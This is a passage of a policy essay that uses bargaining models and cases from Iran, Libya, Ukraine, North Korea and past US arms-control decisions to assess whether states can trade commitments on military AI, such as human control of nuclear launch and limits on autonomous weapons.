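The limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Iran could reverse most of the limits, because it had stored the removed centrifuges under IAEA seal. American sanctions relief was no harder to reverse, since much of it depended on waivers that the president had to keep renewing.

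In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, objecting that its limits would expire and that it left out Iran's missiles. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried to make up for the lost trade, then began to exceed them step by step. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, but by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

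Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and the United States joined in. Britain, France and Germany then invoked the 2015 settlement's "snapback" clause, which would restore the old UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. The sanctions returned in late September 2025, three weeks before the clause was due to expire. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

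On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. A ceasefire took hold on 8 April, and in June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war. China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) describes the terms as Iran published them. The US Treasury would immediately issue waivers for Iranian oil exports. Iran would hold its nuclear programme where it was, and would at least dilute its enriched uranium on a timetable left to a final agreement. Unlike in the 2015 deal, the United States would provide an economic benefit first. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the memorandum would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, so the United States could withdraw that benefit later.

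Iran and the United States had until 17 August to agree on the rest but did not make enough progress, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026). Disagreement over the enriched uranium was still holding up the talks in late November, and mediators were warning of renewed conflict, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Tehran refuses to send the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The two governments still had no final agreement in early December.

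### Why paying a state not to arm can be stable

Three of these four cases ended badly for at least one party, and the fourth, Ukraine's, did too in the long run. Yet Spaniel (2019), in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, finds that the states able to build nuclear weapons outnumber those that have built them by more than five to one, and credits agreements with the gap. That seems too strong, since some of those states had allies to protect them and others never much wanted a bomb. Even Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a sympathetic blog post on an early version of the theory, does not treat such deals as the most important explanation for the gap.

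The theory answers the objection that a state could take the concessions and build the weapon anyway. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, a chapter of *Bargaining over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2019), models a state that can pay to build a weapon and a rival that can offer concessions to prevent it. The example below simplifies the model and uses invented numbers.

Suppose A and B divide 100 every year. B gets 30 now and would get 50 if it had the weapon, which costs 40 and takes a year to build. If each year's benefits again count for 80 per cent as much as the previous year's, a constant yearly amount is worth five times that amount in total.

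- If A raises B's share to 40 for as long as B does not build, B's total is 5 × 40 = 200.
- If B takes 40 this year and builds anyway, it gets 40 − 40 + 4 × 50, which is also 200. It gains nothing by cheating.
- A keeps 60 a year, worth 300. If it paid nothing, B would build, and A would get 70 this year and 50 in each later year, worth 270.

A and B both do better than they would if B armed, because they share the 40 that B would have spent on the weapon. A keeps paying because B would build the weapon if A stopped.

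A deal is possible only if the weapon costs between 16 and 80. At 80 or more, B would not build it even without payment, so A has no reason to offer anything. Below 16, B would demand so much that A would rather let it arm. If the weapon cost 10, B would build it and end up with 220, leaving A with 270. If the cost rose to 20, A could buy B off with 45 a year, which would be worth 225 to B and leave A with 275. This illustrates one of Spaniel's more surprising results, that a state can gain when its own weapon becomes more expensive to build.

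A threat of attack can replace payment. If A could fight and still keep more than 54 a year after the costs of war, it would attack once B started building. Knowing this, B would not start, and A would not have to pay B.

These results rest on demanding assumptions, including that A notices when B builds and that each side knows roughly what the weapon costs and what it would bring. Duck of Minerva points out that the version it describes leaves out secret programmes. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a talk at Stanford University, Spaniel (2016) said deals fail because states are uncertain about what the other can do or has already done, or because a state may expect to lose its ability to build. In the example, A would keep 350 by ending the payments once B could no longer build, so B has reason to build while it still can.

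### Where the four deals broke

The model explains Libya fairly well. Once Libya's equipment was gone, rebuilding would have been slow and expensive, so it could demand less in concessions. If dismantling raised B's cost from 40 to 60, the extra A had to pay would fall from 10 a year to 5, and at a cost of 80 it would fall to zero. Duck of Minerva listed Libya among the successes a year after Qaddafi's death, which is fair if success means that Libya never got a bomb.

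Ukraine avoided this problem for goods such as fuel, which arrived while it still had warheads to withhold, but not for the security assurances, which it needed most after the last warheads had left the country.

However, keeping the ability to rebuild did not protect Iran. The United States ended sanctions relief in 2018 even though Iran could resume enrichment, and when Iran did resume, it faced more sanctions and eventually air strikes. In the model, A provides the benefits only if it prefers doing so to attacking. The United States and Israel evidently came to prefer force, at least for a time, so the capacity that was supposed to secure sanctions relief for Iran also made it a target.

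The model also assumes that each state has fixed interests, which the American record makes doubtful. The Agreed Framework, negotiated under Bill Clinton, collapsed under George W. Bush, and Trump abandoned Barack Obama's agreement with Iran. Only the Iran case clearly shows the effect of a new president, because North Korea's enrichment would have given any president a reason to stop the oil shipments. Other deals continued after a change of government. Kuchma completed his predecessor's exchange, and American sanctions relief for Libya continued when Obama took office. In both cases the other side was still delivering or had already delivered most of what it owed, so the new leader would have gained little by leaving.

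Sanctions relief brought Iran limited benefits even before the United States withdrew it. Many large banks stayed away from Iran after 2016, partly because other American sanctions remained and partly because they feared that the old ones would return. Iran's national airline ordered about 100 aircraft from Airbus and 80 from Boeing, but received only three, all from Airbus. Iranian officials complained that they had carried out physical steps in exchange for permissions that companies were afraid to use. The fuel sent to Ukraine was a more reliable benefit, since later sanctions could not take away fuel already in a reactor.

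Four cases are too few to show how often such deals fail. They are also the well-known ones, and a deal that worked would attract less attention. Under the model, a successful deal produces no crisis and no weapon, so outsiders may never notice it.

### How far this applies to military AI

The freeze at Yongbyon was easy to monitor because North Korea had concentrated its plutonium work in one place the IAEA already knew. Most military AI work has no such site, so inspectors would more often face the problem posed by North Korea's enrichment programme, where the forbidden work went on somewhere they had no right to enter. False suspicions would probably be harder to clear up too. North Korea could let visitors walk through the empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri, but a government has no comparable way to show that it lacks a piece of targeting software.

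Software also changes how much A must give B to keep B in a deal. Suppose that B has agreed to switch off autonomous targeting and could restore it for 5 instead of 40. A would have to give B 48.75 a year to make restoring it unattractive. That would leave A with 51.25 a year, worth about 256, but A could have 270 by giving B nothing and letting it go ahead. The deal fails because B can restore the targeting so easily, even though A can see everything B does. If B could also act in secret, A would have even less reason to make the deal.

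Libya gave up its nuclear program and the leverage that came with it. That may have been a mistake, but it would be hard to repeat with AI. A state that deletes a model probably has a copy and certainly has the engineers, so it can always threaten to resume. For the same reason, the other side can never get the finality that Russia got when Ukraine handed over its nuclear warheads. A limit on something slow and expensive to produce, such as a fleet of autonomous drones, could be hard enough to reverse for a deal to work.

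Chips resemble Ukraine's reactor fuel more than Iran's sanctions relief, because the recipient keeps what has already arrived. This would protect Beijing from the kind of loss Iran suffered in 2018, when the United States reimposed sanctions. But Washington would run the risk that Beijing keeps the chips and abandons its commitments. Reactor fuel carries less of this risk because, unlike chips, it is used up within a few years of loading and poses little military danger. Rented computing power is closer to sanctions relief, because Washington could switch it off. Chinese companies might hesitate to build on it for much the same reason that banks avoided Iran.

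Ukraine's method of exchanging warheads in small lots is probably the most useful thing to copy. For example, China could scrap a few hundred drones for each batch of chips, so that neither side would risk more than one batch. But China could build more drones, whereas Ukraine had no factory to replace the warheads it sent away. The method also suits a promise to destroy weapons better than a promise to use them in a certain way, because a state cannot hand over human control in batches.

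The largest difference may be that the United States and China are both strong. Libya and Iran negotiated under the threat of attack, and sanctions could cut them off from much of the world economy. In Spaniel's model, the threat of attack can take the place of concessions, but that threat is largely absent here because neither country could bomb the other's AI laboratories without risking nuclear war. Both can also veto UN sanctions against themselves, and a snapback clause would bind them only if they agreed to it in advance.

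The parties' strength also helps a deal in some ways. If China gave up a class of autonomous weapons and Washington then stopped delivering chips, China would have lost something, but it would still have its nuclear forces and would be far less vulnerable than Qaddafi was. Two states with similar capabilities might also need no compensation. If each had to give the other 10 a year for its restraint, the two amounts would cancel out, and matching limits would achieve the same result. Chips would be useful mainly where one side was giving up more than the other.

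American elections would cause at least as many problems for an AI deal as they did for the nuclear deals. China would have good reason to ask for most of the chips it was promised before the next president took office. But the United States would also have good reason to send them slowly, because North Korea took eight years of oil while it secretly enriched uranium.

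## Whether a commitment already made can still be bargained with

Libya and Iran delivered first, but the other side had at least promised them something in return. A state that makes a unilateral commitment has no such promise, and it may have given away something it could have sold. The argument for this view has three steps:

1. A concession has a price only while the giver can withhold it.
2. A unilateral commitment ends the giver's ability to withhold it.
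3. The giver has therefore given away what it could have sold.

A government can still withhold things after making a unilateral commitment. It can reverse most such commitments, and it can hold back related things, such as a treaty, inspections or a clear definition of what it has promised. The other side won't make a concession for what it already has, and it will make one for what is withheld only if it wants it and doubts that it would get it anyway. If nobody was ready to offer anything for the original commitment, the government gave up no deal by making it, and may have gained something else, such as a matching promise from its rival.

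### A pledge that costs 1 and is worth 4

Suppose a pledge leaves the giver 1 unit worse off and a rival 4 units better off. If the rival is sure it will not get the pledge for nothing, the two could agree on compensation anywhere between 1 and 4 units. At 2.5, the midpoint, each side gains 1.5. If the giver makes the pledge unilaterally and gets nothing back, it loses 1, which leaves it 2.5 worse off than if it had traded the pledge.

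Now suppose the giver would follow the same rule anyway for its own safety, and the rival knows this. The giver cannot credibly threaten to withhold the pledge, so the rival would have offered nothing for it even before the giver announced it. The giver therefore loses no bargaining power by announcing it.

In an intermediate case, the giver would follow the rule anyway but the rival is unsure of this. If restraint is worth 4 to the rival and it sees a 40 per cent chance of getting it for nothing, it would concede up to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 for a promise. By announcing its commitment early, the giver loses the chance to get that concession. But to keep the rival unsure, the giver has to appear willing to do something it considers dangerous, and the rival might respond by doing the same thing itself.

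The form of the pledge also matters. The figures in this table are based on the assumption that the giver's loss and the rival's gain are both proportional to the change in the chance of restraint.

| Situation | Chance of restraint without payment | Chance with payment | Possible price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge, and the giver would otherwise go ahead | 0% | 100% | 1 to 4 |
| The giver would hold back for its own safety | 100% | 100% | 0 |
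| A policy that the next government could revoke | 70% | 95%, with a treaty | 0.25 to 1 |
| A pledge that takes effect only if the rival does something in return | 0% | 100% | 1 to 4 |
| A pledge in domestic law | 95% | 98%, with a treaty as well | 0.03 to 0.12 |

A state that has announced a revocable policy can still offer to make it permanent, but it will get much less in return than it could have got for the original pledge. A conditional pledge keeps its full bargaining value because the rival gets nothing until it acts. Such a pledge works only if the state really would do what it offers to forgo if the rival refused. It therefore suits a weapon that generals want, but not a promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear launch, which the state would do anyway.

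Once a country has restricted its military AI by law, it can get almost nothing in return for the restriction, since its rival can already rely on it. Legislators could avoid this by making the law conditional, for example by banning a type of drone only until the rival fields one. The rival would then have a reason not to field the drone, and the country's president could not easily waive the condition to please a counterpart at a summit.

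### Why believable promises are harder to sell

A promise is a concession only to the extent that the rival believes it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to convince other states. They can tie their hands, which means ensuring that they will suffer later if they fail to follow through, for example because voters will punish them. Or they can sink costs, which means spending at the start, as when they mobilise troops.

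In Fearon's model, leaders can signal their intentions by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war. They never bluff in equilibrium, so a leader who has sent either signal goes on to do what it implied. Fearon was studying threats to fight, so applying the model to promises of restraint is an extension. A government could tie its hands over autonomous drones by publicizing its promise at home, so that breaking it would be embarrassing, or sink costs by dismantling a production line.

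It is hard for a state to convince a rival that it has already stopped producing a weapon and still get something in return for stopping. A statement at a diplomatic conference does little to bind the state, so the rival should discount it, and the state can still bargain with much of the restraint it announced. Dismantling the production line would be far more convincing, but the state could no longer ask for much in return.

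Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s as a way for the United States to make its threats credible. Reiter argues that leaders in practice avoid tying their hands and prefer flexible commitments. If that also holds for promises of restraint, most unilateral commitments can still be bargained over later.

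Making a small pledge early could even help a state bargain with a larger one later, because the other side has to believe that the state will stop, as Volpe found for nuclear programmes. Suppose a rival would make concessions worth 10 for a larger limit if it were certain of compliance, and watching the state keep the small pledge raises its confidence from 40 to 60 per cent. The most it would concede rises from 4 to 6. The state recovers the 1 it gave up in the small pledge if it can capture at least half of that increase. But keeping an easy promise is only weak evidence that a state would keep a hard one, so years of human control over nuclear launch would not reassure a rival much about drones.

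### First steps that invite a response

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that a state could benefit from moving first. In 1961 he told a student meeting that the pattern of the arms race offered some hope, because each great power was already geared to respond to the other's moves (The Harvard Crimson, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, 1961). The political scientist Mulford Sibley made a similar point in a passage that Horowitz quotes in *Unilateral Initiatives*. Sibley observed that each side had built up the arms race through its own decisions, without a treaty, so perhaps each could reduce it in the same way.

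Osgood set out his method, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), in a 1962 book. The nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn summarises it in a 2013 Belfer Center post, *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*. A state announces a conciliatory step that is small and reversible enough not to endanger its security, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the state takes a bigger one. If not, the state can reverse its step.

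In GRIT, unlike in a sale, the state acts before the rival has agreed to anything, but it still expects something in return. Suppose two rivals can each make the pledge in the example. If both did, each would be 4 − 1 = 3 better off.

- If one side promises first and never withdraws, its average gain is 4r − 1, where r is the chance that the other side matches it. With r at 60 per cent, that comes to 1.4.
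- If it negotiates instead, it gains 3 when the talks succeed and nothing when they fail. Negotiating is better only if the talks have more than about a 47 per cent chance.
- If it promises first but withdraws after a trial period that costs it 0.2, its average gain rises to 1.72.

The ability to withdraw is therefore useful even to a state that hopes not to use it. It also gives the rival a reason to respond, since a rival that expects the pledge to continue regardless can benefit from it without offering anything in return.

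President John F. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear testing is the usual example of success. He announced it on 10 June 1963, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. Bunn adds that the two superpowers also made reciprocal cuts in the production of nuclear material, in defence budgets and in troops in Central Europe. But Kennedy pledged not to test in the atmosphere only so long as other states did not. In the same speech he announced that talks on a test ban would soon open in Moscow. Both superpowers had also completed large series of tests the year before. The halt probably helped, but the Soviet leadership already had reasons to want a treaty.

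Laboratory evidence gives Osgood some support. In a typical experiment, two people repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other, and one of them is following a script. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed such work in 1978 and found that a scripted player who announced a cooperative move and then made it tended to draw more cooperation from the other. The players were mostly students with little at stake. They did not answer to a legislature and could see at once whether the other player had kept their word.

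The public may be less patient with restraint that other countries don't match. In a survey experiment published in 2016 by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries were doing so. A president who gave up such weapons alone would probably face growing pressure to reverse the decision. A rival would then value the promise less, but would also be more likely to believe a warning that it might not last.

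### Five cases from older arms control

American presidents have several times given up a weapon or an activity without an agreement. The results were mixed.

| Decision | Was a payment on offer? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon renounces biological weapons, 1969 | No | Moscow joined a treaty ban in 1972 and secretly broke it |
| Carter cancels the B-1 bomber, 1977 | No | No matching step |
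| Carter defers the neutron bomb, 1978 | Moscow had proposed mutual renunciation, and NATO had planned a different trade | Moscow said it would not build the weapon unless Washington did, but kept deploying new missiles |
| Bush withdraws most short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | No, but Bush asked for similar steps | Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later |
| Biden's government stops destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | No | Dozens of countries joined, but Russia and China did not |

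**Biological weapons.** President Richard Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, because his officials had concluded that they were of limited use to a country with nuclear weapons and that poorer states might copy them. Moscow had insisted on negotiating over chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped this demand in 1971, which opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

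Nixon could have kept US biological weapons and demanded inspections in return for giving them up. He would probably have failed, because Moscow was refusing intrusive inspections in other talks at the time. Former Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, even though the United States had destroyed its stockpile, which is about as strong a signal as a state can send.

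President Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1, a long-range bomber, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on long-range nuclear weapons. Critics complained that he had got nothing in return. Carter told reporters that he would have gone ahead with the bomber if he had seen it simply as a bargaining chip, but that he preferred to spend the money on other weapons, chiefly cruise missiles for existing bombers. Moscow had little reason to reward the decision, because it replaced one way of reaching Soviet territory with another. President Ronald Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981, so whatever bargaining value it had was not lost for good.

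**The neutron bomb** is the best case for the argument about lost bargaining power. It was a warhead designed to kill tank crews with radiation while causing less blast damage than an ordinary nuclear warhead. By March 1978, American officials had worked out a plan with their allies: the United States would begin production, then offer not to deploy the warhead if Moscow gave up its new SS-20 missiles. President Carter instead deferred production and said his final decision would depend on Soviet restraint.

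Washington never offered the trade, and Moscow might well have refused it. West European governments faced strong public opposition to the warhead and were reluctant to host it, so the threat to deploy it was not very convincing. Reagan ordered production in 1981 and kept the warheads in the United States.

NATO's next move gives some idea of what a firmer threat could achieve. In December 1979 it decided to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate limits on them. The missiles began arriving in 1983, and under the INF Treaty of 1987 the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Holding out produced a much better exchange, but it took eight years and a new Soviet leader, and relations were dangerously bad for part of that time.

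**Short-range nuclear weapons.** President George H. W. Bush withdrew nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles from bases abroad, and took short-range nuclear weapons off ships, a month after a failed coup in Moscow. American officials feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its smaller and more scattered warheads. Many of the American weapons had lost their purpose when Germany reunified. A treaty might have taken years, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Bush acted.

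In the same speech, Bush proposed that both countries agree to eliminate their land-based missiles with multiple warheads, rather than scrapping America's unilaterally. A treaty signed in January 1993 provided for this but never came into force. Bush gave up weapons he no longer needed and kept for negotiation those that could still win concessions. The informal withdrawals had no verification, and American officials have since accused Russia of not completing them.

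In November 2021 Russia tested an anti-satellite missile by destroying one of its own satellites, which left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris said that the United States would not conduct tests of this kind. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on other states to make the same promise. Russia and China voted against.

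A halt to its anti-satellite missile tests gave the United States little to bargain with, because it depends heavily on satellites that debris could hit and had already shown in 2008 that its missiles could destroy one. Russia and China had long wanted a treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States rejected. There is no public sign that either would have made concessions in return for a halt to American tests.

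Moscow responded most fully in 1991, when it had its own reasons to secure the weapons. It did least over the B-1, when it had no similar bomber it wanted to give up. The responses seem to have depended more on what the rival already wanted than on who went first. However, five well-known American decisions cannot settle the matter, and they don't cover states that held out for concessions, got them and kept quiet about it.

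### Human control of nuclear weapons

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the clearest early promise on military AI in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper of 29 July 2022 for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They undertook to keep people involved in, and in control of, every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. They described this as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they were telling their rivals that they already did it.

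They attached no condition to their commitment to human control. Elsewhere in the paper, they called on other states to join them in halting the production of material for nuclear weapons, but they did not ask other states to join the commitment to human control.

The United States made the request almost two years later. On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that it "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" (The Japan Times, 2024). He also said that "we would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI", according to Fox News. Dean was asking China and Russia for a commitment while assuring them that the United States would keep its own even if they refused.

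But Washington gave up no usable threat, since China would hardly have believed one to let AI launch American missiles.

China was still slow to commit. In September 2024 it declined to endorse the outcome document of a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, mainly because of wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Two months later Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement. Russia does not appear to have made a similar promise.

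Congress went a little further in December 2024, when it used the annual defence act to make it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy carries no penalty, so it falls well short of the pledge in law in the example. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have not formally committed to rule them out. Governments could therefore still trade a formal, binding commitment, though it would add little to what each side already expects.

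### Did China gain by waiting until Lima?

China made its promise 28 months after the three Western governments, and its clearest gain was narrower wording. The Western promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision, and the Seoul document used the same language. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself. China therefore promised nothing about the warning systems and intelligence analysis a leader would rely on, where AI is more likely to be useful.

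The argument about lost bargaining power has some force here. If the United States had not already made the broader promise by November 2024, it could have offered it then in exchange for the same promise from China. But China might have refused anyway, and the United States had its own reasons to keep people involved in warning and analysis, so the loss was probably small.

China could also easily withhold something Washington wanted, a public statement that it would keep people in charge of nuclear launch. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted a public declaration until the Lima meeting, and describes the result as a big victory for Biden. The statement may therefore have been worth a modest concession to Washington, even though the restraint behind it was not. This fits MacCarthy and Schonander's view that the two governments negotiated only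 over when and how to announce the restraint.

If Beijing got a concession in return for the Lima statement, it is not visible. Beijing may have valued a calm last meeting with Biden, or expected a worse reception from his successor. It lost little by waiting, since no sanction or chip rule appears to have depended on its answer. But it did not win a major concession either, so Lima is weak evidence for holding out, because a state can wait a long time and still get nothing for a commitment that few others value.

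### American policy on autonomous weapons

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09. It last updated the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and requires senior officials to review some weapons before development and again before use. It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

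This gave a rival very little, because the directive is the Pentagon's instruction to itself, which it can change without asking anyone abroad. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

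The update could change what the United States could get in return for restraint. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that chooses targets and directs drones, as well as the drones themselves. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a narrower revision. Under the CSIS definition, a later promise to limit "autonomous weapons" would cover much more of what the American military is building, so Washington could ask for more in return. Compliance would also be harder to check, because the promise would extend to software.

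The other American initiative was the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of non-binding principles that includes a responsible human chain of command. The Biden administration released it in February 2023, on the last day of an international summit in The Hague, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) reported that 47 states had endorsed it by November. The number later reached 53, with China, Russia, India and Israel not among them, according to TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*.

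The first version of the declaration repeated the 2022 promise on nuclear weapons, but Washington dropped that passage from the revised text it published in November 2023. States that endorsed the declaration could join its meetings and working groups, but there is no sign that the United States offered them anything unrelated to it, or that China asked for anything in return for joining. Washington was inviting other states to follow, much as Osgood recommended, except that it had not said it would reverse course if its rivals stayed out.

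Washington did reverse course, but for domestic reasons. Just Security reports that the declaration's process stopped after the change of administration in 2025. That October the United States also voted against a UN resolution on military AI it had previously supported, arguing that it could lead to centralised control over American forces. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 limits the use of AI only to "any lawful use". Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that 35 states supported the summit in Spain, down from about 60 at each of the two earlier summits.

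Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) describes governments at the summit as facing a "prisoner's dilemma". They might all be safer if they all accepted limits, but each worried about being the only one to do so. Conditional pledges are one answer, but the summit documents contained none.

Meanwhile, other states have much more reason to believe that the United States would go ahead. The Pentagon's group for autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the administration then asked for roughly $54 billion for fiscal 2027, according to CSIS. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

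A US promise to limit autonomous drones might therefore win larger concessions now than it would have in 2023, despite everything the United States had already said about responsible use. Suppose such a limit is worth 100 to China. In 2023, China might have seen a 50 per cent chance of American restraint without a deal and a 90 per cent chance with one, so it would have offered concessions worth up to 40. If the spending has cut the chance without a deal to 10 per cent, and the reversals of 2025 have cut the chance with a deal to 60 per cent, China would now offer up to 50. But if China thinks there is only a 45 per cent chance that the next president would keep the deal, it would offer no more than 35.
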